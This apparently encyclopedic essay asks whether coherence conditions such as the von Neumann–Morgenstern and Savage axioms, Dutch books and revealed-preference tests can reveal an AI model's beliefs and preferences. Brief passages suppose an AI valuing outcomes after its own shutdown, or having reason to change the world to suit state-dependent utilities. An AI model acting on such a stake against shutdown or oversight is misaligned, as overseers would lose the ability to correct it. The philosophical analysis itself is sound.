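# Can Coherence Requirements Substitute for Knowing an AI's True Preferences or Beliefs?

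## What coherence means and what it might replace

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices fit together with its beliefs and desires, and many of its central results concern coherence. An agent is coherent when its degrees of belief obey the rules of probability and its preferences obey a short list of consistency conditions, called axioms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Frank Ramsey sketched the idea in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti gave the word "coherent" its technical meaning in 1937. Both were thinking of people, but in the past few years researchers have begun to apply the same conditions to AI systems, particularly language models.

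They do so because users can see what a model writes and chooses, but nobody can directly observe what it believes or wants, or be sure that it believes or wants anything. When a model puts the chance of a recession at 30 percent, the figure might express a settled estimate that also shapes its other answers, or it might only reflect the wording of the question. Testing for coherence requires only the model's answers. How far it can substitute for knowing what the model believes or wants is disputed.

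### Beliefs, preferences and the axioms

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. An agent prefers A to B when it takes A to be more desirable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that many economists treat a preference as nothing more than a disposition to choose, while most philosophers treat it as a judgement that explains the choice. The difference matters for AI because, on the economists' view, a record of a model's choices is a record of its preferences, whereas on the philosophers' view it is only evidence of them and could mislead.

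A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent how strongly an agent prefers them. The expected utility of an option is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Suppose a coding agent has a utility of 10 for finishing a job today, 6 for finishing it tomorrow and 0 for breaking the program. A quick fix that is equally likely to finish the job today or break the program has an expected utility of 5. A slow fix that is certain to finish the job tomorrow has an expected utility of 6, so an expected-utility maximiser with these utilities picks the slow fix. Any agent whose choices fit that pattern counts as an expected-utility maximiser, whether or not it does the arithmetic.

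In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that one can start from preferences alone. They considered preferences over lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with known chances, and laid down four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B falls between A and C in the agent's ranking, there is some gamble between A and C that the agent finds exactly as good as B.
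- Independence: an agent who prefers A to B keeps that preference when both options acquire the same chance of the same third outcome.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A result of this kind is called a representation theorem. Leonard Savage published another in 1954 for the more common case in which the agent isn't told the probabilities, and his axioms yield credences as well as utilities.

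Philosophers have contested several of these conditions. A person may have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty. This violates completeness, but many philosophers see nothing irrational in it. A forced choice hides such gaps, because a model that has to answer A or B will usually pick one. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) counts any answer outside the offered menu as a failure of completeness. Since a language model gives every entry in its vocabulary some small probability, it can never meet that condition perfectly while it picks its words at random.

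Maurice Allais published a famous counterexample to independence in 1953. Many people choose $2,400 for certain over a lottery with a 33 percent chance of $2,500, a 66 percent chance of $2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of the same people choose a 33 percent chance of $2,500 over a 34 percent chance of $2,400. The second pair is the first with a 66 percent chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so independence requires the same choice both times. A model that had learned this pattern from human writing would fail a coherence test, even though many thoughtful people make the same choices.

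The usual defence of the axioms is that breaking them can leave an agent worse off by its own standards. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 with three possible contracts: A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank lowers pay only a little, but prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. Starting with A, the academic pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The academic now has the original contract again but is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the trades. A money pump is a series of trades like this one, each acceptable to an agent, that together leave it worse off by its own preferences.

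An academic who foresaw the whole sequence could avoid it by stopping at C, since taking B would lead to buying back A at a loss. Gustafsson grants this but constructs other sequences, including one with the payment at the first step, that exploit even an agent who reasons backwards from the end.

The counterpart for beliefs is a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent would accept individually at its stated probabilities but that together guarantee it a loss. For instance, a forecaster who gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for another that pays a dollar if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the forecaster loses 20 cents either way.

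### Three jobs for coherence

Buchak writes in *Decision Theory* that philosophers came to the field with two interests, how one ought to act and what actions reveal about the actor's mind. Work on AI draws on both and uses coherence for three separate purposes.

One use of coherence requirements is to measure a model's preferences and beliefs. A researcher offers the model many pairs of outcomes, records its choices and, if they are coherent enough, computes a utility function that fits them. A similar method works for beliefs. If a model would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails, it presumably thinks heads is more likely. For measurement, coherence has to lead to the right beliefs and utilities, so it is a serious problem if a different set of probabilities and utilities fits the choices just as well.

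Another use of coherence is to predict how future AI systems will behave. Nobody knows what an AI system built ten years from now will want. But if every sufficiently capable system had to become an expected-utility maximiser, some conclusions about its behaviour might follow whatever its goals, provided that coherent behaviour is distinctive enough to predict anything. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), whose primary author is Katja Grace, gives a cautious version of this argument. Grace finds that any system whose own choices could thwart its preferences faces some pressure towards coherence, but she finds no guarantee that it will become more coherent and no good estimate of how strong the pressure is.

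Coherence requirements might also be used to check or train a model when no correct answers are available. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes giving models synthetic choice problems, measuring how badly their answers violate the axioms, and penalising the violations in training, all without human feedback or known outcomes. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) carried out the checking part of this plan on stock-market forecasts. For each set of probabilities a model stated, they computed the largest profit a bettor could guarantee against it, which did not require knowing what the stocks later did.

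This last job is the least demanding, because a check is useful if failures point to real faults, even when a pass proves little about accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is sure every stock will rise by precisely 150 percent is perfectly coherent, and Andrews warns that the beliefs and utilities of a fully coherent model "could be arbitrary". So coherence could fail at measurement and still be useful as a check. Choices that fit a hundred utility functions do not identify a model's preferences, but a contradiction among its forecasts still shows that at least one of them is wrong.

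### Four things called coherence

Arguments about coherent AI often go wrong because "coherence" has at least four meanings in this literature. It is safest to reserve the unqualified word for obeying the axioms of decision theory. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested language models for this kind of coherence in *Sparks of Rationality*. They turned the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms into questions and scored each model by the share of its decisions that complied.

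Coherence is different from giving the same answer every time. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can bring different answers, and rewording it can change them further. This variation doesn't necessarily break an axiom. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* notes that a model that is indifferent between two options should choose each of them half the time. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) found milder variation in five models that chose between moral principles in short vignettes. In 36 of 60 sets of choices, the options a model picked more often than not fitted a single ranking of the principles, but the model followed its ranking at least nine times in ten in only 8 sets. Andrews would be stricter about wording, and would count it as a violation if a model made conflicting choices when the same problem was described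 in different ways. That is a reasonable rule for training, but a poor score may then reflect sensitivity to phrasing more than conflict among the model's preferences.

Another sense of coherence concerns only mistakes. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model that gets something wrong gets it wrong in the same way each time. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated attempts. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that by this standard a broken model that gives every question the same answer is extremely coherent. In the comments, one reply from the paper's side accepted the point about the broken model, and another conceded that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

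Finally, people call a system coherent when it stays on task over a long job. Hägele and colleagues illustrate the opposite with an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down. AI companies care a great deal about this kind of coherence because they want to sell systems that can work alone for hours or days.

Mixing these senses can make a measurement unreliable. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who later co-wrote *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked six scientists to rank 60 animals, people, organisations and machine-learning models by coherence. The question combined three phrasings: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour matches a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. The rankings differed widely between raters, and Sohl-Dickstein suspected that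 the raters had understood the question differently.

An AI can have some of the four properties and lack others, as an invented case shows. A company's AI assistant orders paper from one of three suppliers, Ash, Birch and Cedar, and Ash is the right choice. Suppose the assistant always picks Ash over Birch, Birch over Cedar and Cedar over Ash. It repeats its answers perfectly but violates transitivity. Now suppose that after retraining it is indifferent among the three and picks at random. It breaks no axiom, but its answers and mistakes change from day to day. After another round of training, it always ranks Cedar first, Birch second and Ash last. Its choices are transitive, it repeats its answers, and it makes the same error every time, so its error-incoherence is 0. But if it were left alone with a month of orders, it might drop the job after a week to redesign the order form, whereas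 the version that chose at random might have completed every order.

### Five views

On the most hopeful view, coherent choices reveal an agent's beliefs and utilities, so we could learn them by asking enough questions. Critics reply that many combinations of beliefs and utilities fit the same choices, however coherent those choices are. Interpretationists doubt that there is any further fact to dispute, because they hold that an agent's beliefs and preferences are whatever best makes sense of its behaviour. Others care more about predicting future models than measuring present ones, and hold that capable AI must become coherent because incoherence wastes what the system values. Andrews and others consider coherence a useful check on a model but not a substitute for other evidence about it.

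Part of the disagreement is philosophical, mainly about whether behaviour could ever single out one set of beliefs and utilities. Experiments can address much of the rest, including whether current models' choices fit a single utility function and whether the probabilities they state are consistent with one another. Experiments can also test whether the preferences researchers measure guide what a model does on real tasks, and whether coherence grows as models get larger, reason for longer or receive more training. If current models turn out to be incoherent, it is unclear how much that should reassure anyone who fears goal-directed AI, meaning systems that reliably act to bring about particular outcomes across varied circumstances.

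## The view that coherent choices reveal beliefs and utilities

In 1926 Frank Ramsey suggested that the degree of a belief is, roughly, how far someone is prepared to act on it. If he was right, we can measure an agent's beliefs by observing its choices. An agent that will pay up to 30 cents, and no more, for a ticket that pays a dollar in a recession has a credence of 0.3 in a recession, provided its other choices fit with that one. We can measure utilities in the same way, by what an agent will give up or risk to get what it wants. On this view, coherence makes these measurements trustworthy, because when thousands of choices all fit one set of credences and one utility function, those are the agent's credences and utilities.

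Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives the example of Robert, a hospital administrator with $100 million to spend who wants only to save as many lives as he can. If Robert turns down a chance to save one person for $300,000 and pays $900,000 to save another, he could have saved the same number of people and kept $600,000 for others. To avoid such waste, he has to behave as though a life had a fixed price, even if he finds it offensive to set one, except for a few options too big for the remaining budget. Anyone who sees which options he funded can estimate that price. If he funded everything below $500,000 a life and nothing above $600,000, the price is between those figures, and his decision on an option at $550,000 would narrow the range.

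### Prices for bets

Bruno de Finetti built a theory of probability on this idea in 1937. As Skyrms explains in *Coherence*, de Finetti treated a person's probability for a proposition as the value that person places on a contract that pays a pound of gold if the proposition is true and nothing otherwise.

If these contracts paid in dollars instead of gold, they would be the rain tickets that cost the incoherent forecaster money earlier. An agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain makes the same mistake on a smaller scale, paying $1.10 for a pair of tickets that will return exactly $1. If its credences were 0.6 and 0.3, a bettor would buy both tickets from the agent for 90 cents and collect the dollar. Neither trick works if the two credences add up to 1.

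De Finetti's theorem extends this to any finite set of events. No Dutch book exists against a set of credences if and only if some probability function agrees with all of them.

A proof that incoherent credences allow a Dutch book must show how to construct one for each way of breaking the rules of probability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Dutch books gives these constructions. For example, an agent might have credences of 0.3 in rain, 0.2 in snow and 0.6 in "rain or snow", in a place where the two never fall on the same day. A bettor sells the agent the "rain or snow" ticket for 60 cents and buys separate rain and snow tickets from it for 50 cents in total. If it rains or snows, the agent collects on the combined ticket and pays out the same amount on one of the others, so it loses 10 cents whatever the weather.

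John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently published proofs of the converse, that coherent credences never allow a Dutch book, in 1955. Suppose an agent's credences are 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, and each ticket pays $1 if it wins. A bettor has the agent buy three rain tickets at 60 cents and sell two no-rain tickets at 40 cents. The agent ends up $2 ahead if it rains and $3 behind if it doesn't, so by its own credences the expected value is zero (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0). Every ticket bought or sold at the agent's credence has an expected value of zero, and expected values add, so any package of such tickets also has an expected value of zero. A package that lost money in every possible outcome would have a negative expected value, so there must be some outcome in which the agent doesn't lose. A coherent agent can still go broke by being wrong about the weather or by betting against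 someone with a better forecast.

The "if and only if" matters to anyone who wants to infer beliefs from answers. Andrews points out that if a model's stated probabilities pass the test, no further test of the same answers could show that the model is irrational, because some set of beliefs would produce those answers.

### Gambles as a measuring instrument

However, monetary bets are a crude way to measure beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry imagines someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. This person might accept either of two $2 bets but refuse to take both, since losing both would mean walking home. The refusal reflects the need for bus fare, not the person's beliefs about the bets. Ramsey noted that when the stakes are tiny, people may not bother to bet. To avoid both problems, a researcher needs a scale that measures how much a person values each outcome, and von Neumann and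 Morgenstern showed how to build one from choices between gambles.

An agent prefers outcome A to B and B to C. It can choose either B for certain or a gamble that yields A with some known chance and C otherwise. If the chance of A is 100 percent, the agent takes the gamble, and if it is zero, the agent takes B. By the continuity axiom, there is a chance in between at which the agent finds the two options equally good. If that chance is 70 percent, the utility of B is 0.7 on a scale from 0 for C to 1 for A.

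The choice of 0 and 1 is a convention, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Scoring C at 0, B at 7 and A at 10, or adding a million to each score, would represent the same preferences. The gamble fixes B's relative position between C and A.

The numbers are measurements, rather than relabelled choices, because the researcher can use them to predict choices beyond those that produced them. Suppose the researcher adds an outcome D and finds that the agent values it exactly as much as a gamble with a 0.3 chance of A and a 0.7 chance of C. The researcher then offers the agent either B or a coin flip that gives A on heads and D on tails. By independence, the researcher can replace D with the gamble it matches. The coin flip then amounts to a 0.5 chance of A from heads plus a 0.15 chance from tails, or 0.65 in total. B is worth a 0.7 chance of A, so the agent should choose B. If it chooses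 the coin flip, either it has broken an axiom or the original measurements were wrong.

The same method can measure credences. Let the agent choose between winning a prize if it rains tomorrow and winning the same prize if a ball drawn at random from an urn of 100 is red. The agent picks the rain bet when 50 balls are red, picks the urn bet when 70 are, and is indifferent at 60, so its credence in rain is 0.6. Because both bets offer the same prize, the researcher doesn't need to know how much the agent wants it, only that the agent wants it and wants it equally whether or not it rains. Critics attack this last assumption.

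Both procedures rely on chances that the agent already accepts, such as those set by the makeup of the urn. Ramsey had found a way to do without them. He looked for an event that the agent doesn't care about for its own sake and would as soon bet on as against. If the agent is indifferent between "A on heads, C on tails" and "C on heads, A on tails", its credence in heads must be a half, whether or not the coin is fair. An outcome it values exactly as much as either bet then has a utility halfway between those of A and C, and Ramsey could mark out the rest of the scale by repeated halving. He could then use the scale to measure the agent's other credences. If an outcome with a utility of 0.6 is exactly as good to the agent as getting A if it rains and C if it doesn't, its credence in rain is 0.6.

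### Savage's theorem

Leonard Savage gave the idea its most complete form in 1954. His agent chooses among acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every state the world might be in. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and is holding a sixth that may be rotten. One act is to break it into the bowl, which yields a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and no omelette if it is rotten. Another is to throw it away, which yields a five-egg omelette in either state but wastes the sixth egg if it is good.

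Savage kept completeness and transitivity. His best-known further axiom, the sure-thing principle, requires an agent choosing between two acts to ignore any states in which they have the same outcome. Other axioms separate tastes from beliefs. The agent's ranking of outcomes must not depend on the state, and its preference for betting on one event over another must not depend on the prize. A more technical axiom allows the states to be split as finely as one likes, for instance by adding coin tosses to the description of the world.

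If an agent's preferences satisfy all the axioms, there is exactly one probability function, together with a utility function that is unique apart from its scale and zero point, such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. Coin tosses replace the urn, and nobody has to tell the agent their chances. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences, and if the agent is indifferent about which one to bet on, each must have a probability of 1/1,024. Suppose the agent prefers betting on rain to betting on a set of 614 sequences, but prefers betting on a set of 615 to betting on rain. Its credence in rain then lies between 0.5996 and 0.6006, and more tosses can make this range as narrow as we like.

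The strongest support for the hopeful view is that an agent's preferences alone, without access to its mind, determine a single set of beliefs and as much of a utility function as can be determined.

The theorem's assumptions are demanding. As Andrews notes, the agent must have preferences in every conceivable comparison. For the cook, the conceivable acts include one that ruins the omelette if the egg is good and produces a six-egg omelette if it is rotten. No cook could perform this act, yet the cook must have a definite preference between it and every other act. Ten states and ten outcomes already give ten billion acts, and Savage's axioms can only hold with infinitely many states. So no real agent, human or artificial, will ever supply the full record of preferences that the theorem requires. The theorem describes where endless questioning of a perfectly coherent agent would lead, but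 it doesn't provide a practical procedure for questioning a language model.

### Working from a finite record

Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem starts from a finite list of purchases, which a researcher might actually have. Suppose an AI assistant has $8 a day to spend on apples and oranges. On Monday apples cost $1 and oranges $2, and it buys 2 apples and 3 oranges. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and it buys 3 apples and 2 oranges. Each day it could have bought the other day's basket for $7, so Monday's choice suggests it prefers Monday's basket, while Tuesday's choice suggests it prefers Tuesday's. No utility function that rises with the amount of fruit can fit both purchases.

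Afriat's condition, which economists now call the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, rules out such conflicts even across a long chain of purchases. One basket is revealed preferred to a second if the agent bought the first when it could have afforded the second, or if a chain of such purchases links the two. The condition requires that the first basket cost at least the agent's full budget on the day the agent bought the second. By Afriat's theorem, a list of purchases meets this condition if and only if there is a continuous utility function, rising with the amount of each good and with diminishing returns, under which every purchase was the best the agent could afford.

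The proof also supplies a way to find the utilities. The researcher looks for a utility u for each basket and a positive number λ for each day, the value of an extra dollar on that day, such that for any two days s and t:

u(s) − u(t) ≤ λ(t) × (cost of basket s at day t's prices − cost of basket t at day t's prices)

For the purchases above, Tuesday's utility minus Monday's must be at most −λ(Monday), and Monday's minus Tuesday's must be at most −λ(Tuesday). Adding these inequalities would require zero to be at most a negative number, so they have no solution.

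Now suppose the assistant had bought 4 apples and 2 oranges on Monday, and 2 apples and 4 oranges on Tuesday. Each basket would have cost $10 on the other day, more than the $8 budget, so the purchases don't conflict and they pass the test. Setting both utilities to 8 and both values of λ to 1 solves the inequalities. An agent that maximized the number of apples times the number of oranges would make these purchases. So could an agent that doubles the count of whichever fruit it has less of and adds the count of the other. These agents disagree about baskets that neither of them bought. The first considers 8 apples and no oranges worthless, while the second considers them exactly as good as Monday's basket. Afriat's theorem doesn't provide the uniqueness that Savage's does, so the researcher has to ask more questions to get it.

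The questions also have to be well chosen. If prices had stayed the same from Monday to Tuesday and only the budget had grown, any purchases that spent the whole budget each day would have passed the test.

Afriat's theorem concerns preferences alone. In 2015, Federico Echenique and Kota Saito proved a counterpart that also covers beliefs, and Andrews proposes using it on AI models. Suppose an agent can buy "rain dollars", which pay $1 if it rains, and "dry dollars", which pay $1 if it stays dry. Rain dollars cost 60 cents and dry dollars 40 cents, and the agent spends its $10 budget on 12 rain dollars and 7 dry ones. An agent that doesn't enjoy risk would buy more of the more expensive kind only if its credence in rain were at least 0.6. Later, with the prices swapped and a budget of $5, it buys 2 rain dollars and 7 dry ones, which makes sense only if its credence in rain is at most 0.4.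 The purchases pass Afriat's test, since the first package would have cost $9 the second time, more than the agent's budget, but no single credence in rain fits both. If the agent got no news about the weather in between, its choices aren't evidence of a stable belief, even though some utility function over packages would explain them.

### Whether a sure loss is a fault in the beliefs

An old objection to the betting argument is that losing money is a practical misfortune with no clear bearing on whether one's beliefs are any good. Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara wrote in 1979 that being bound to lose money "just isn't epistemologically relevant to the truth of those beliefs" (quoted in Joyce 1998, *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*). An incoherent agent can also refuse to bet. It might even profit, because a bettor who took the wrong side of each trade would give it a sure gain.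 The philosopher Alan Hájek calls such a set of trades a "Czech book".

Ramsey answered that the loss is a symptom of an underlying fault, which is that an incoherent agent's choices depend on how the options are described. The agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.5 values a rain ticket and a no-rain ticket at $1.10 together. But holding both tickets is the same as holding a dollar, which the agent values at $1. It therefore puts two prices on the same thing under different descriptions, even if no one ever offers it a bet.

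In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996), David Christensen argued that this still wrongly located the fault in the agent's preferences. He imagined beings with beliefs but no preferences. If one of them thought rain more likely than "rain or snow", its beliefs would surely be flawed, though it could never make an inconsistent choice. In his version of the argument, a credence of two-thirds sanctions odds of two to one as fair, other things being equal, but needn't make anyone willing to bet. If a set of odds allows a sure loss that one can work out without knowing any facts about the world, the odds are flawed, and so are the beliefs that sanction them all.

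The bus fare is a problem here too, because bets that are fair individually may not be fair together. Christensen later restricted the argument to "simple agents", who value only money and value each dollar equally, and argued that credences that are defective in them are defective in everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry replies that the defect in a simple agent lies in its combination of beliefs and preferences, so the same beliefs might be harmless alongside different preferences. That seems right, and it means the depragmatised argument depends on preferences more than its name suggests. Christensen (2001) observes in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* that the argument from representation theorems also depends on a link between beliefs and preferences.

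Joyce's own solution does away with bets. He starts from the idea that credences can be closer to or further from the truth: if it rains, a credence of 0.9 in rain was more accurate than one of 0.6. A common measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, takes the gap between each credence and the truth (1 for a true proposition, 0 for a false one), squares it and averages the results. Lower is better. Here is how the agent from the rain example does, next to one that has trimmed both its credences by 0.05:

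| Credences in rain and no rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.2050 | 0.3050 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.2025 | 0.3025 |

The coherent pair is more accurate whether or not it rains, so the incoherent agent could have known, without checking the weather, that its credences were less accurate than they could have been. On a graph with one credence on each axis, the coherent pairs lie on the straight line between (1, 0), the ideal if it rains, and (0, 1), the ideal if it doesn't. Any pair off that line is further from both ends than the nearest point on the line is.

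According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), the result holds not only for squared gaps but for every continuous measure that is "strictly proper", meaning that anyone with coherent credences expects them to score better than any alternative. On each such measure, for every incoherent set of credences there is a coherent set that scores better however the world turns out, and no coherent set is beaten in this way. The restriction to strictly proper measures matters because, if people were scored by the plain, unsquared gap, someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain would expect to score best by claiming to be certain of it.

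Philosophers still argue about which measures are legitimate. Ben Levinstein objects that how much a question matters can depend on the answers to other questions. For example, a stranger's well-being matters far more to someone in a world where the two meet and fall in love. If the score gives such questions more weight in some worlds than in others, it is no longer strictly proper and the argument fails. But in plain cases like the weather, the accuracy argument seems a good answer to Kennedy and Chihara, because it is based on a fault in incoherent credences that concerns only their relation to the truth.

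The same reply also makes measurement harder. De Finetti often wrote as if a person's credence were the number that person would report when penalised by a squared-error score. Joyce objects that one might as well define temperature as whatever thermometers measure. Christensen allows that preferences, elicited in the right way, can be very reliable evidence of belief, though he denies that belief consists in them. It still has to be shown that the reported number tracks credence. De Finetti did argue that an agent that wants only money, and maximises the amount it expects to keep, will always report its true credence. But this argument assumes that the agent wants the prize and maximises expected utility. When a language model plays for imaginary dollars, those facts about its preferences are among the things the researcher is trying to find out.

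## The view that coherent choices leave beliefs and utilities undetermined

Betting odds reveal an agent's credence only if the prize is worth the same to the agent whichever way the bet turns out. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains and a ticket that pays a dollar if it doesn't. Its credence in rain could be 1/2, with money worth the same to it in either case. Its credence could also be 1/3, with money worth twice as much to it in the rain because it will want a taxi. It would still be indifferent, because the rain ticket has an expected utility of 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 and the other ticket has an expected utility of 2/3 × 1 = 2/3. Both kinds of agent are coherent, and no bet on the weather would distinguish them.

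### Trading belief against value

The same thing can be done to any coherent agent. Let p(s) be its credence in a state s, and u(s, x) the utility it gets from outcome x in that state. Pick any other credences q(s) that add up to 1 and are never zero, and define a new utility function:

v(s, x) = u(s, x) × p(s) / q(s)

Since q(s) × v(s, x) equals p(s) × u(s, x), every option has the same expected utility as before. Even a credence of 1/100 in rain fits the original choices if money is worth 99 times as much to the agent when it rains as when it doesn't. Adding a fixed amount to the utility of everything that happens when it rains also leaves the agent's choices unchanged, because it raises the expected utility of every option equally. So we can never tell from its bets whether the agent likes rain.

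Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane set out this problem in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990). Savage's theorem derives a single probability function from an agent's choices, but that function is unique only if each outcome has the same utility in every state, which his axioms don't guarantee. The axioms forbid rankings of outcomes that vary with the state, so they exclude someone who prefers an umbrella to sunglasses only when it rains. But an agent that values money twice as much in the rain still prefers more money to less in any weather, so it can satisfy every axiom. If that agent's credence in rain were 1/3, anyone who applied the theorem to its choices would get 1/2.

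Stipulating that utility is the same in every state does not help either, because the credences we infer then depend on the unit of payment. In a simplified version of an example from the 1990 paper, a dollar will be worth either 100 yen or 150 yen tomorrow, and the agent is indifferent between a ticket that pays $1 in the first case and a ticket that pays $1 in the second. If a dollar has the same utility in both cases, the agent's credence in each is 1/2. If a yen has the same utility in both cases, the agent's credence in the first must be 0.6, because the tickets pay 100 yen and 150 yen, and 0.6 × 100 = 0.4 × 150. *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, by the economists Karni and Schmeidler, gives axioms for agents whose utilities depend on events and finds that the probabilities are no longer unique. The paper needs a separate economic argument to select one set.

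An AI system's choices may be hardest to interpret when they concern events that affect the system itself. If it would pay nothing for a ticket that pays a dollar after its developer shuts it down, it may consider a shutdown impossible, or it may have no use for money afterwards.

A researcher who only wants to predict further bets can ignore this problem, because every rescaled pair of credences and utilities predicts the same bets, even after the agent learns something new. Which pair is correct matters to anyone who wants to use the agent's credence as a forecast. It also matters if the agent might one day be able to change the weather, because an agent that gets more utility from money when it rains has a reason to make it rain.

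Some beliefs and values may leave no trace in behaviour at all. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, reconstructs an argument to this effect by the philosopher David Lewis. Take three possibilities that differ only in ways that never affect what the agent experiences or does, such as three histories of a galaxy it will never observe. Here are two interpretations of the agent, with Elliott's numbers:

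| Possibility | Credence (first) | Value (first) | Credence (second) | Value (second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 6 | 0.3 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

On both interpretations, the three credences add up to 0.6 and the credence-weighted average value is 7. The agent would therefore behave the same way under either interpretation, whatever evidence it received. But on the first interpretation it considers possibility 3 the most likely and the best of the three, while on the second it is certain that possibility 3 is false.

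Elliott also doubts that researchers can collect the exhaustive record of choices that Ramsey's and Savage's theorems require. An agent offered one of the stranger sets of options would change its beliefs in response, so its choice might not reveal the preferences it had before. For example, a language model asked to choose between curing a disease and saving a species may well conclude that it is being tested.

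### Being describable as a maximiser

The critics so far have granted that a coherent agent maximises expected utility, and have asked only which utilities and credences it has. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, don't assume that the agent maximises expected utility at all. A representation theorem establishes that we can describe the agent as an expected-utility maximiser, but they point out that such a description need not be true, since we can also describe a cash machine as a bank teller with a tireless work ethic.

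They imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him all the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty, while his preferences stay the same. He is now confident that a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler, and he would value endangering her, but he still prefers and chooses the plan that keeps her safe. His choices satisfy the axioms as well as before. The theorem therefore still assigns him the credences and utilities he had before the blow, which no longer describe him.

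One could object that attitudes so disconnected from preference wouldn't be beliefs and desires at all. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this is a psychological claim that no representation theorem contains, and that it is probably false. Beliefs are tied to fear, anger, memory and perception as well as to preference. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off the desk. Someone who inferred their beliefs from that choice could conclude that they thought cockroaches were dangerous.

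Lyle Zynda made a related point in *Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief* (2000). Suppose an agent's choices fit a probability function p. We can also describe the agent as having degrees of belief b = 9p + 1, which run from 1 to 10. These break the rules of probability. If p is 1/2 for rain and 1/2 for no rain, the two b-values are 5.5 each and add up to 11, although a certainty gets only 10. But if the agent weights each utility by b − 1 rather than b, which equals 9p, it ranks every option as an expected-utility maximiser with probabilities p would. The agent therefore makes the same choices under both descriptions, even though they give it different degrees of belief and a different decision rule.

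This seems to be a mere change of scale when b = 9p + 1, but other cases are harder to dismiss. An agent might have a degree of belief of 0.25 in rain and 0.25 in no rain, and weight utilities by the square roots of these numbers, 0.5 and 0.5. Its bets would be coherent. If asked how likely rain was, it could sincerely report 25 percent, but a researcher who trusted the bets would infer 50 percent and conclude that the report was wrong.

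Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, responds by reversing the argument. He notes that nothing in these theorems makes the constructed probabilities match an agent's degrees of belief. He would rather start with credences that Joyce's accuracy argument supports and derive from them what the agent ought to prefer. This may be a better foundation for decision theory, but it means giving up on inferring credences from choices.

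### Rational, anti-rational or indifferent

A researcher who can't assume that the agent is any good at getting what it wants has still more room for error. This problem comes up in inverse reinforcement learning, a family of machine learning methods for inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The reward function scores each action in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, add a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. All the agent's biases and mistakes belong to the planner. A researcher who knows the entire policy still has to work out both the planner and the reward function.

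Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any policy. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces that policy regardless of the reward function.

A robot that waters a plant whenever the soil is dry could be doing so for at least three reasons. Its reward function might give it a point for watering a dry plant, and it picks the action with the highest score. Its reward function might instead take away a point for watering a dry plant, and it picks the action with the lowest score. Or its reward function might be zero everywhere, and it waters plants out of habit. The rational, anti-rational and indifferent robots would all behave identically, so if the behaviour of one is coherent, the behaviour of the others is too.

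Armstrong and Mindermann prove that we can't identify the true explanation of a person's behavior by preferring the simplest one, which is the usual way to choose between theories that fit the data equally well. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose someone has written a program that specifies a person's true planner and reward function. Running it yields the person's policy, and a few more lines turn that policy into an explanation by habit, or into a reward function that gives a point for whatever the person does. These empty explanations are therefore never much longer than the true one. Reversing the sign of the reward function and having the planner reverse it back also takes only a few lines, so what a person wants and its opposite are about equally simple to describe.

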